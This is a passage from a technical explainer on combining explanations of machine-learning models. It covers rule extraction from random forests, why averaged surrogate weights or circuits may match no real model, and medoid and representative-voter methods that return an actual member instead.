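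In a larger comparison, SIRUS was again the most stable method but nearly the least accurate. MOSS was about as stable as SIRUS on 24 of the 31 data sets (the paper elsewhere gives the total as 30) and explained about 10% more of the variance on those 24, on average. Compared with FIRE, a method that selects for accuracy, MOSS lost about 2% of the explained variance but was nearly three times as stable.

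*SR4-Fit* (2026) proposes another rule-based method and tests it in 30 trials on each of six classification data sets. SR4-Fit and RuleFit had the highest stability on all six, far above a random forest and a single tree, whose scores were near zero. But RuleFit was among the least stable methods in the comparison by Bénard and colleagues, so stability scores depend heavily on the test and are hard to compare across papers.

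A method can also ignore frequency. The method in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) chooses rules and their weights together to minimise prediction error, within a limit on the number of rules, and can shorten long rules at the same time. In a survey of American households, an ensemble of 500 trees, containing 32,000 rules, explained 55% of the variance in income. Ten extracted rules explained 50%, while a single small tree explained 28%.

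### Scoring the combined rules as a model

All of these methods turn the selected rules into a function that gives one output for each input, so an analyst can run the function on the fidelity test and compare its outputs with the network's. If the function is within the tolerance and belongs to the allowed class, it is a valid model, and the list of rules explains it exactly. The aggregate is then realisable, however crude the counting that produced it. A bad selection leads to a low score instead of a false explanation. The merged XOR tree, for example, would fail the test because half of its outputs are wrong. The majority's answers about income and debt cannot be tested this way because they do not define a function.

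A list of rules meant to explain a network has to be scored against the network's predictions. Bénard and colleagues scored SIRUS against the true outcomes because they intended it as a prediction method. Two classifiers that are each correct on 80% of cases can disagree on up to 40% of them, so similar accuracy is weak evidence that a list of rules imitates a network. Mairhöfer and colleagues instead trained SIRUS on a random forest's predictions, which makes it a surrogate in the sense used here. They also compared each simplified model's features with the forest's, and concluded that similar predictions are not enough to explain a forest.

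The analyst should also score the final list on inputs that were not used to select the rules. Rounding the average to yes or no, or deleting two rules to fit the list on a page, produces a different model, which may fall outside the tolerance.

If a loan officer asks whether the model uses both income and debt, the analyst can find out by changing each feature in the scored list, without checking how the original surrogates voted. A rule's frequency, however, describes the forest. If 60% of the trees contain a rule, that does not mean the rule accounts for 60% of a decision, or that any one tree contains all the rules on the list.

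## Averaging over different mechanisms

Running a combined rule list on the fidelity test exposes a bad combination of rules. The same check matters when analysts average models' weights or other internal parameters. Two surrogates can have identical outputs but very different weights, and a model with their average weights may behave like neither.

### Curved and separate sets of good models

Suppose a network outputs $x$, and each surrogate multiplies $x$ first by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$:

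$$y=w_1w_2x.$$

With a tolerance of zero, a surrogate is faithful exactly when $w_1w_2=1$. The weights (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) are both faithful. Their mean is (2.125, 2.125). The product of these averaged weights is 4.52, so a surrogate that uses them gives an output about 4.5 times too large. The averaged weights are consistent, because a model with those weights exists, but they are not realisable. They are representative only with a stated error of 1.875.

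The cause is the shape of the set of faithful weights. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and the average of points in a convex set always stays inside it. In the two-copy example, the faithful weights sum to 1 and form a straight line, so their average is faithful too. Weights with a product of 1 form a hyperbola, a curve with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The average of the exact surrogates $(a,1/a)$ and $(b,1/b)$ has the product

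$$\frac{a+b}{2}\cdot\frac{1/a+1/b}{2}=1+\frac{(a-b)^2}{4ab},$$

which equals 1 only if $a=b$. The average of two different exact surrogates is therefore never exact. The size of the error depends on how far apart they are:

| Surrogate 1 | Surrogate 2 | Average weights | Output for input $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0.25) | (0.25, 4) | (2.125, 2.125) | $4.52x$ |
| (1.25, 0.8) | (1, 1) | (1.125, 0.9) | $1.01x$ |
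| (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

Averaging surrogates with similar weights does little harm. If the average of $x^2$ over the data is 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, weight products from 0.9 to 1.1 meet the tolerance. The average of two exact surrogates on the same branch then meets it if the larger first weight is less than about 1.86 times the smaller.

An analyst who knows the shape of the set can sometimes find coordinates in which it is straight. On the positive branch, the logarithms of the weights sum to zero, so the branch is a straight line in log coordinates. Averaging the logarithms of (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) and converting back gives (1, 1), which is exact. This does not work for the last row of the table, because negative weights have no real logarithm and there is a gap between the branches. For a large network, nobody knows the shape of the set well enough to find such coordinates.

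Averaging the surrogates' outputs avoids the problem. Both surrogates output $x$, so the mean model does too, and the results on signed attributions still hold. The mean model contains the two surrogates side by side, and neither has the weights (2.125, 2.125).

### Two older experiments

Golowasch, Goldman, Abbott and Marder demonstrated this failure in 2002 with simulated neurons. Several electrical currents flow through each neuron's membrane, and each current has a maximal conductance, which limits how strongly it can flow. Of 2,000 such neurons, 164 fired in the same pattern, a single spike followed by a sustained plateau. Their voltage traces were similar, but their maximal conductances for the sodium current and one potassium current varied considerably.

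The team built a new neuron from the average conductances of the 164 neurons, and it fired three spikes per burst instead of one. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, concludes that this neuron did not accurately reflect any of the individuals averaged. If the set of conductances that produce one spike were convex, the average neuron would also have fired one spike. The set must therefore be curved or in separate pieces, though we can't determine which from this one average.

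Marder and colleagues found that living neurons vary as well, with any given property of the same identified neuron differing two- to sixfold between crabs. Marder attributes the neurons' reliable behaviour to conductances that vary together. Averaging each conductance separately ignores these combinations, much as voting separately on each split ignored which splits belonged to the same tree.

Unusual conditions can reveal differences that normal behaviour hides. At 11°C, the rhythm that controls part of the crab's stomach looks normal in every animal. At higher temperatures it breaks down differently from animal to animal. The query that ruled out two of the credit formulas worked in the same way.

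Marder adds that means often describe individuals well. Averaging is most misleading when the data mix distinct groups. For example, averaged brain scans may show two active areas even though each person uses only one of them.

Pooled data can also look like clear evidence for a single method. In 1987, Robert Siegler studied how young children add small numbers. Earlier researchers had found that average solution times rose with the smaller number. They inferred that children count up from the larger number, so that for 6 + 3 they count "seven, eight, nine". Siegler's pooled times supported the same conclusion. But he had also recorded how the children solved each problem, and they had counted up from the larger number on only about a third of the trials. On the others they recalled the answer, counted from one, split the problem into easier ones or guessed.

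For example, suppose children solve four addition problems that each have the answer 9. They either recall the answer, which takes 2 seconds, or count from one to nine, which takes 6 seconds.

| Problem | Trials with recall | Trials with counting from one | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 + 1 | 100% | 0% | 2 seconds |
| 7 + 2 | 75% | 25% | 3 seconds |
| 6 + 3 | 50% | 50% | 4 seconds |
| 5 + 4 | 25% | 75% | 5 seconds |

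The average rises by one second for each unit of the smaller number. A child who counted up from the larger number, taking one second to start and one second per count, would produce exactly these times, but no child in the example does this.

### What analysts average when they combine circuits

A language model consists of attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. A circuit is a small set of these components, or of the connections (edges) between them. Discovery methods usually score each edge by replacing its signal with one from an altered input and measuring or estimating the change in the model's output. They then keep the highest-scoring edges.

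Analysts combine circuits, or the scores behind them, in three situations:

| The analyst averages over | What stays the same | Why the circuits may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The trained model and the discovery method | The model may process some inputs differently from others |
| Runs or settings of a discovery method | The trained model and the task | The method may be noisy, or may choose between interchangeable edges |
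| Separately trained models | The task, and often the architecture | Training may have produced different circuits |

Only variation over inputs or over trained models can reflect a real difference in how a model computes. Variation over runs of a method on one model reflects the method or spare connections in the model.

### Averaging over inputs

Most discovery methods score every edge on each input in a dataset and average the scores. Suppose half of the inputs rely on edge $a$ and the other half on edge $b$, with a score of 1 for the edge in use and 0 for the other. Each edge averages 0.5, and the method keeps both, although no input uses both. If instead only 4 inputs in 100 rely on $b$, its average score is 0.04. An edge that scores 0.05 on every input then ranks above $b$, and the method may drop $b$.

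Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this on three language models and four tasks. In one task the model adds two numbers. Another, entity binding, asks which object is in a named box after a list of objects and boxes. They measured the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $G$ as

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

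where $m$ is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and a wrong one, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component switched off. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Switching off a component here means giving it the signal from an altered prompt.

They first found a circuit for each task separately, then one for a dataset that mixed two tasks equally. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with about 8 billion weights, were:

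| Data used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other's task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks. The mixed circuit works on both. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither, so it is mostly a combination of the two.

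Unlike the averaged weights (2.125, 2.125), the merged circuit passes the fidelity test. Extra edges often do little harm on inputs that don't need them, so an analyst can't tell from a high score whether a circuit contains one mechanism or two. Describing the merged circuit as the way the model handles these inputs would be wrong for every input, because the addition problems don't use the entity-binding part and the entity-binding problems don't use the addition part.

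Analysts rarely mix addition with entity binding by accident, but even a single task may involve several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks, changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of item but keeping the task the same. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task. Across the three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 on the variant for retrieving the eighth item.

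These totals are weak evidence about tasks in general, because 101 of the 136 pairs came from entity binding. For sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred both ways. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. A pair that transfers only one way might involve two mechanisms, or a single mechanism that needs a few more parts for the harder variant.

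As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose grouping inputs by their individual edge scores before averaging, then finding a circuit for each group. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the groups mostly separated the two variants, and for four of these pairs the resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping was not consistently more informative than a random split. The method is therefore most useful where the mechanisms differ most.

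### Different circuits, possibly one mechanism

A list of edges can be too detailed a description of a mechanism. If a signal can reach its destination through either of two connections, one circuit may include the first and another the second, even though both do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that different edges are therefore not enough to show that two mechanisms differ.

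They gave five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights, a copying task. The model reads a sequence of unrelated words, then the beginning of the same sequence again, and has to supply the word that came next the first time. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency ranges and a control with words sampled by their natural frequency. They ran the discovery method three times for each model and frequency condition, with fresh words every time, which gave 75 circuits.

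The method, ACDC, goes through the edges one by one and removes those that can be cut while changing the model's output by less than a threshold. The circuits for rare and common words differed, and in the four larger models those for rare words were bigger. This looks like specialisation, but runs on the same frequency range differed almost as much. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges for a given range appeared in all three runs.

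The differences had little effect on what the circuits did:

- When the researchers tested a circuit on the data from another run in the same frequency range, its accuracy was on average between 0.990 and 1.017 times its accuracy on its own data, depending on the model.
- Edges that appeared in the circuits for only one condition (a frequency range or the control) achieved nothing alone. Adding them to the edges that all five conditions shared raised the largest model's accuracy by 0.756 on the condition they came from and by 0.733 on the others.
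- In models with at least 160 million weights, replacing the model's internal state for one input with its state for an input from another frequency range made the output follow the replacement in at least 94% of cases. The rate was practically the same when both inputs came from one range.

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have detected one. The researchers therefore trained small models on a task in which a cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or give a memorised answer. They confirmed in six models that the two rules relied on different components. In these models, circuits for the same rule transferred almost perfectly between runs, but edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

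Bayat Makou and colleagues don't claim that all differences between circuits are illusory. They studied one family of fairly small models and varied only word frequency. Their transfer test could miss an advantage for circuits tested on their own frequency range if it was smaller than 0.013 to 0.026 accuracy points, and their circuits don't distinguish positions in the text. Circuits from different frequency ranges also transferred well on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, but the researchers ran fewer tests on it.

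The two studies are compatible. In the study by Rai and colleagues, every pair of variants transferred for sequence completion, which is the same kind of copying that Bayat Makou and colleagues used. The variants that failed to transfer changed the position of an item or the form of the problem. Unlike a change in word frequency, these changes may alter how a model has to compute the answer.

The copying study also weakens the evidence from the 86 pairs that transferred in one direction. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, while circuits for more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Yet the model's internal states were interchangeable. So one-way transfer can arise because one circuit leaves out edges that another includes, even if the model uses the same mechanism throughout.

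### Averaging over runs and settings of a method

Spare connections make the choice of combination rule important. Suppose three discovery runs study a model in which any one of several edges can carry a signal that the task needs:

| Edges kept by the three runs | On all lists (intersection) | On most lists (majority) | On any list (union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $a$, $b$ | none, so the circuit fails | $a$, works | $a$ and $b$, works |
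| $a$, $b$, $c$ | none, so the circuit fails | none, so the circuit fails | all three, works |

Each run returns a working circuit, but the intersection fails in both cases and the majority fails in one. The union works but grows with every run, and it includes edges that are unnecessary for the task.

The Pythia results match this pattern. The edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a method at least three times and keeping the edges that most runs select. The resulting circuit may not match the circuit from any single run, so it needs its own fidelity test.

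The fidelity test must remove every edge that is not in the circuit. Many studies instead keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one selected edge. In the copying study, this looser test raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest. An intersection that fails the strict test can therefore score almost perfectly on the looser one.

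*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) combines circuits from different settings of one method. For a single prompt, a discovery method produces a graph of learned features and the effects between them, and an analyst prunes the graph with one threshold for features and another for edges. Parekh pruned the same graph under several pairs of thresholds and recorded the share of pairs under which each edge survived. The consensus circuit contains only the edges that survived under every pair.

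If each setting is stricter than the one before, the intersection is the circuit from the strictest setting. Parekh found this on all 50 prompts for one model and all 20 for another. Pairing a strict threshold for features with a loose one for edges, and the reverse, usually avoids this. With nine such settings, the consensus matched one of the individual circuits on only 8 of the 50 prompts and none of the 20.

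The consensus circuits were about 40 times smaller than the unions, but with nine settings they kept 81% of the total strength of the graph's edges in the first model and 89% in the second. Parekh also copied the activations of the consensus features from a prompt with a different answer into the original prompt, on 20 prompts. The model's output moved towards the other answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features and 34.2 for all the features in the union. So the consensus features matter, but the experiment doesn't show that they are enough on their own. An edge also gets a perfect score if it survives every threshold the analyst tried, which doesn't show that it would survive a different discovery method.

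Because CIRCUS works on one prompt at a time, it cannot merge mechanisms from different prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do combine results over a dataset. They delete each example at random with a fixed probability $p$, run a discovery method on what remains and repeat this many times. A component is in the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the method leaves it undecided. With a chosen level of confidence, each decision stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

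$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau=0.9$ and $p=0.9$, the formula gives 4 examples.

Anani and colleagues report that their circuits had up to 80% fewer components than ordinary ones and were up to 56% more accurate, including on images unlike those used to find them. Leaving out unstable components seems to remove some accidental ones. The guarantee covers only stability, so a certified circuit can still merge different mechanisms. In a dataset that is half addition and half entity binding, almost every large random sample contains both tasks, so the edges for both would probably pass the vote.

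Another option is to average the scores from different methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, did this for a competition to find circuits. They used three fast methods that estimate the effect of replacing each edge's signal, and a slower one that learns which edges to keep, starting from the scores of a fast method. They tried the mean, a weighted mean, the maximum (similar to a union) and the minimum (similar to an intersection), and the mean worked best. The competition measured how well the circuits performed the task and how far their behaviour was from the full model's, both over a range of circuit sizes:

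| Method | Task performance (higher is better) | Difference from the model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fast method alone | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of the three fast methods | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Slow method alone | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

These are averages over three model-task pairings on the competition's private test data. The average of the three fast methods was no better than the best of them on either measure, although Mondorf and colleagues describe its gains as consistent. On one pairing, its task performance fell from 1.15 to 0.79.

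The average of all four methods had the best task performance, but a score above 1 means the circuit does the task better than the full model. The difference from the model is the more relevant measure for an explanation of the model. By that measure, the average of all four only equalled the best fast method.

Averaging makes more sense here than in the earlier examples. The fast methods all estimate the same quantity, the effect of replacing an edge's signal in one particular model, so their errors can partly cancel. But each method already averages its scores over the inputs, so combining the methods does not separate mechanisms that the model uses on different inputs.

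### Averaging over separately trained models

Surrogates usually come from separate training runs, so the main question is how much separately trained models differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted the components that carry a task variable, such as whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. They ran a network on two inputs and replaced the activations of some components in the first run with those from the second. The replacement succeeds if the output then follows the second input. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of components for which the success rate exceeds a threshold.

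They trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, on this odd-or-even task. Each had six hidden units and reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 90%, the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The average circuit size is 2.7 units, which doesn't match any of the networks.

The same method found differences between language models. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Five models with the same architecture, differing from one another only in random seed, needed two each. All six models were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. At a higher threshold of 95%, some of the five needed two heads and others three, so the seed alone can change the measured size of a circuit.

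Combining these circuits directly would make little sense. Head 3 in layer 9 of one model has no particular connection to head 3 in layer 9 of another, so averaging scores by position has the same numbering problem as averaging learned features. This also limits what the comparison shows. Rai and colleagues and Bayat Makou and colleagues could test a circuit on other inputs because they worked within one model, but testing it in another model requires matching the heads first. Two networks may also use the same method but spread it over two units in one and three in the other.

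The threshold also creates differences between sets that work almost equally well. A set of two heads with an 89% success rate fails a 90% threshold, while one at 91% passes. He et al. found that circuit size could change during training while accuracy stayed at 100%. In one recurrent network, the circuit shrank from four units to three between two checkpoints because the best set of three units had just passed the threshold.

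He and colleagues also show that an explanation's possible values can have a gap. Integrated information, a measure from one theory of consciousness, quantifies how much a system's parts act as a whole. They calculated it for networks of four units and proved that, in one small region of very similar networks, it is always either below 0.273 bits or above 0.870 bits. If two networks in this region had values of 0.27 and 0.89, their average would be 0.58, a value that no network in the region has.

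Even surrogates with very high fidelity can have this kind of error. He and colleagues fitted surrogates to as many as 262,144 recorded steps of random four-unit networks. Among the surrogates that predicted the steps almost perfectly, 1% still gave a value of integrated information that was wrong by more than 20%. Such errors occur near a jump in the measure, where a tiny change in the weights can move a surrogate to the wrong side. Averaging over several surrogates there would mix values from both sides of the jump.

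## Returning an actual model instead of an average

Averaging values from both sides of a jump can produce a value that no network has. An analyst can avoid this by reporting the exact explanation of a single model that has passed the fidelity test. This model can be one of the members, a new surrogate in the allowed class, or the mean model. If the members explain the network in several distinct ways, the analyst can also report one member for each way.

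### The most central member

The medoid of a set of explanations is the one with the smallest total distance to the others. One of the surrogates in the set always produces it, so it is exactly representative and therefore realisable.

Suppose a third training run in the two-copy example returns the weights (0.4, 0.6). They sum to 1, so this member is also faithful. The table gives the distance between each pair of members, measured as the largest difference in any single weight:

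| Member | To (2, −1) | To (−1, 2) | To (0.4, 0.6) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| (−1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 3.0 |

The medoid is (0.4, 0.6). The average of the three, (0.47, 0.53), is almost the same, but no training run produced it. Reporting only the medoid hides the disagreement between the members. A reader who sees (0.4, 0.6) would conclude that raising either column alone raises the output, which is false of the other two members and of the network, which ignores the second column.

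*Ultra Fast Medoid Identification via Correlated Sequential Halving* (2019) points out that the medoid of a set of single numbers is their median when distance is the absolute difference. The faithful weights here lie on a straight line, so the medoid is the member with the median weight on $x_1$. Extreme members therefore have little influence. If the first run had returned (100, −99), which is also faithful, the medoid would still be (0.4, 0.6), but the average would be (33.1, −32.1).

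Like the average, the medoid depends on how often training returns each member. If one more run returned (2, −1), that member would tie with (0.4, 0.6) at a total of 4.6, and if two more did, it would become the medoid.

The medoid also depends on the kind of explanation. The permutation importance scores of the three members are (8, 2), (2, 8) and (0.32, 0.72). Their total distances are 13.68, 13.28 and 14.96, so the medoid is now the member with weights (−1, 2), and the member that was most central by its weights has the largest total distance. The analyst therefore has to choose the explanation method and the distance before looking at the results.

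Finding a medoid by comparing every pair takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 members and 5 billion for 100,000. The 2019 paper's method avoids most of them by comparing each member with a random sample of the others, but it has a small chance of returning the wrong member.

### Representative trees

Researchers also use medoids to explain random forests. The most representative tree of a forest is the tree with the smallest average distance to the others. Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, compare trees by how much they use each feature $v$, with less weight for splits further from the root:

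$$U_i(v)=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,l_i(k)-1}} .$$

The sum covers the splits in tree $i$ that use $v$. $l_i(k)$ is the level of split $k$, counting the root as level 1, and $L_i$ is the number of levels in the tree. The distance between two trees is the sum of the squared differences between their scores across all features.

In the XOR example, every tree gives a score of 0.5 to $a$ and 0.5 to either $b$ or its copy $b_2$. Trees 1 and 3 are at distance 0 from each other and 0.5 from the other two, so all four trees tie with a total distance of 1. The choice between them is arbitrary, but each reproduces the network perfectly, whereas voting split by split gave a tree that was right only half the time.

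In a real forest, a representative tree needs its own fidelity test. The model to explain is now the forest instead of the network, and the trees were trained on recorded outcomes, not on the forest's predictions. A tree may therefore be typical of the forest and still predict quite differently from it.

The tree may also be hard to read. Mairhöfer and colleagues note that forests usually grow their trees with few restrictions, so the selected tree can be deep and can split on irrelevant features. Even the first split may use one, because the forest considers only a random subset of the features at each split. In the simulations by Kronziel and colleagues, only four or eight of 100 features directly affected the outcome. The most representative trees used irrelevant features much more often than artificial representative trees did, partly because Kronziel and colleagues first screened the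 features available to the artificial trees. Selecting existing trees took less than a second of computing time, while building artificial ones took about 12 minutes.

However, Mairhöfer and colleagues found that the most representative tree came closest to the forest's use of features in their classification simulations. Which kind of tree is better depends on whether the analyst wants to describe the forest or the process that generated its data.

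### Why rules that return an input are safe

For yes-or-no statements, a theorem in Grandi and Endriss's *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation* (2013) shows what is special about returning a member. The paper considers members that all answer the same list of questions. A constraint is any logical condition on the answers, such as "a model that uses income and uses debt also uses both". A rule for combining answers preserves a constraint if the combined answers satisfy it whenever every member's answers do.

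The theorem states that a rule preserves every possible constraint exactly when it always returns one member's full set of answers. The rule may copy different members for different combinations of answers. Grandi and Endriss call such a rule a generalised dictatorship, because an ordinary dictatorship copies the same member every time.

One direction is immediate, since a copy satisfies whatever the original satisfies. For the other, suppose some combination of the members' answers gives a result that differs from every member's answers. For each member, we can pick one question on which the result differs from that member's answer. Every member then satisfies, through its own picked question, the constraint that at least one picked question has the answer its member gave. The result violates this constraint because it gives the opposite answer to every picked question.

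In the earlier example of income and debt, the majority's answers were that the model uses income, uses debt and does not use both. These differ from surrogate A's answers on "uses both", from B's on "uses debt" and from C's on "uses income". The constraint from the proof is therefore "the model uses both, or does not use debt, or does not use income". This is equivalent to saying that a model that uses income and uses debt uses both, which the majority's answers violate.

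The theorem is about preserving every constraint, and other rules can preserve particular ones. With an odd number of members, taking the majority answer to each question preserves any constraint that connects only two answers, such as "the model uses income or debt". If the majority answers violated this constraint, more than half of the members would not use income and more than half would not use debt. At least one member would then use neither, and would itself violate the constraint.

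This argument fails for three connected answers, and changing the number of votes required does not help in general. In the earlier example, where three surrogates each use a different two of three features, a threshold of one or two votes gives a model that uses all three, and a threshold of three votes gives a model that uses none. By Grandi and Endriss's formulas, no single threshold for three members preserves both "uses at least one of the three" and "does not use all three".

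An analyst who knows the relevant constraints can choose an aggregation rule that preserves them. For surrogates, the most important constraint is that some valid model gives the combined answers, but nobody can write this condition down for large model classes. Returning one of the surrogates being combined satisfies it anyway. The same reasoning applies to numerical answers, because if those surrogates were the only valid models, no valid model would give an aggregate that differs from all of them.

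### The most representative voter

The theorem doesn't help to choose a member, and always reporting the first surrogate would satisfy it. Endriss and Grandi (2014), in *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters*, look for better choices among these rules. They study two in detail:

- The average-voter rule returns the voter whose answers have the fewest disagreements with everyone else's. It is the medoid, with distance measured as the number of differing answers.
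- The majority-voter rule returns the voter whose answers are closest to the majority's.

In one of their examples, 41 voters answer three questions. Twenty answer no, yes, yes; ten answer yes, no, yes; and eleven answer yes, yes, no. The majority says yes to all three questions, although no voter does. These majority answers disagree with the voters' answers 41 times, once per voter. The average-voter rule returns no, yes, yes, which disagrees 42 times, so requiring a real voter's answers adds only one disagreement here.

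Endriss and Grandi proved that, for both rules, the total number of disagreements is less than twice the lowest total any set of answers could achieve, unless that total is zero. For the average-voter rule, a slightly weaker bound follows from the fact that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct distance (the triangle inequality). This weaker bound therefore also holds for the medoid under any distance that obeys the inequality. No rule that returns one voter's answers can guarantee a better bound. If five voters each say yes to a different one of five questions, answering no to everything gives 5 disagreements, but any voter's answers give 8.

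The two rules can give very different results. The following table recasts another of their examples as 23 surrogates and five features:

| Number of surrogates | Features used |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 2, 3 |
| 10 | 4, 5 |

No feature appears in a majority of the surrogates, so the majority's answers describe a model that uses no features. The majority-voter rule returns the surrogate closest to this, which uses only feature 1, although 21 of the 23 surrogates ignore that feature. Its answers differ from those of the other surrogates 65 times in total. Under the average-voter rule, a surrogate that uses features 2 and 3 ties with one that uses features 4 and 5, with 48 disagreements each.

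The average-voter rule is also more predictable when analysts pool batches of surrogates. If two batches contain the same sets of answers in different proportions, and the rule selects the same set in both, it also selects that set in the combined batch. The majority-voter rule doesn't guarantee this. It is faster, but both rules are fast, whereas searching all permitted combinations of answers for the one with the fewest disagreements quickly becomes infeasible.

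*Representative-Voter Rules* (Endriss, 2014) also describes a rule that picks the most common set of answers. It would return no, yes, yes in the example with 41 voters, but is less useful for attributions because two training runs seldom give exactly the same numbers.

### One member for each group

In the table with 23 surrogates, the two tied explanations have no features in common, and ten surrogates support each. Breaking the tie would hide one of them for no good reason, so the analyst should report both.

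With more complicated explanations, an analyst can use a clustering algorithm to find such groups. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) uses k-means to divide the models' explanations into a chosen number of groups around group averages, then keeps the models near the centre of each group. It chooses the number of groups using silhouette scores, which compare each explanation's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) groups trees by comparing their complete rules, regardless of the order in which the trees test the conditions, and reports the medoid of each group. In the XOR example, this comparison would treat trees 1 and 3 as equivalent.

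A small change in one member can change which explanations are grouped together. Of the three members in the two-copy example, (0.4, 0.6) is closer to (−1, 2) than to (2, −1), so an algorithm that makes two groups puts those two together. If the third run had returned (0.6, 0.4) instead, it would have joined (2, −1). In the first credit example, the faithful formulas range continuously from income alone to deposits alone, so any boundary between groups is arbitrary, but k-means still returns as many groups as the analyst requests. Grouping inputs by their circuit scores had a similar limit and worked best where the mechanisms differed most.

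A group may also contain different mechanisms if the explanations don't distinguish them. The AND, OR and majority rules for the three credit records all gave each record an attribution of one third, so clustering by attribution would put them in one group.

To measure what grouping adds for random forests, Kronziel and colleagues clustered the 500 trees of each forest into one to ten groups, took one tree from each group, and averaged the selected trees' predictions. They compared this with using the trees closest to the rest of the forest, random trees, and trees built from random groups.

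In both simulations, the artificial trees matched the forest's predictions better than the same number of existing trees. On most of the 19 real data sets, existing trees did better, and the difference grew with the number of trees. Grouping trees by similarity usually made the artificial trees match the forest more closely than random grouping did in the simulations, and often did so on the real data. However, in the larger sets, randomly chosen trees often matched the forest almost as well as the most representative ones, so much of the improvement came from averaging more trees. Kronziel and colleagues tested whether predictions were stable, but not whether the groups or the selected trees were. They note that trees can make similar predictions through different decision paths.

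Averaging the selected trees produces another mean model. To show distinct mechanisms, an analyst has to present the trees separately and report the fidelity of each.

Other methods look for varied models without first forming groups. *Exploration of the Rashomon Set Assists Trustworthy Explanations for Medical Data* (2023) starts from a reference model, usually the one with the lowest loss, and adds the models whose feature profiles differ most from it and from each other. A faster version compares each new model only with the last one added, so it could alternate between two extremes and return several nearly identical models. Both versions aim to show how far models can differ, so the models they return may not be typical.

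Trying every valid model is seldom possible. Even with ten yes-or-no features, there are more than $9\times10^{20}$ possible decision trees of depth 4. In *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, Li, Barnard and Deng (2024) instead start from any trained model, add a layer that alters its inputs, and search for alterations that keep the loss within the tolerance. They discard a model if another model gives every feature the same attribution.

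The starting model can limit which models the search reaches. If the added layer only rescales each feature separately, a search that starts from the weights (1, 0) in the two-copy example can never give $x_2$ a nonzero weight. From (2, −1), the same search can reach every faithful linear surrogate.

A later paper, *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* by Li, Barnard and Deng, reports tests on one synthetic task and five real data sets. Its method covered at least as wide a range of explanations as exhaustive methods did, with up to about 100 times fewer models. The exhaustive methods included TreeFARMS, which lists all the good small decision trees. The small set is convenient for a reader, but it doesn't show how often training would produce each explanation.

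### Building a surrogate near the aggregate

An analyst who has an aggregate explanation $a$ can search the allowed class for the valid model with the closest explanation, which is the surrogate $g$ that minimises the distance between $E(g)$ and $a$ subject to $D(g)\le\varepsilon$. If $a$ is realisable, the smallest distance is zero and the search only confirms this.

In the two-copy example, the average of the absolute weights was (1.5, 1.5), which no faithful linear surrogate has. The closest faithful surrogates are the two original members, with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2). They tie because each of their absolute weights differs from the average by 0.5. Searching for the surrogate closest to the average permutation scores of (5, 5) gives the same tie. The analyst therefore still has to choose between the two, but now knows that the average is well away from every valid model.

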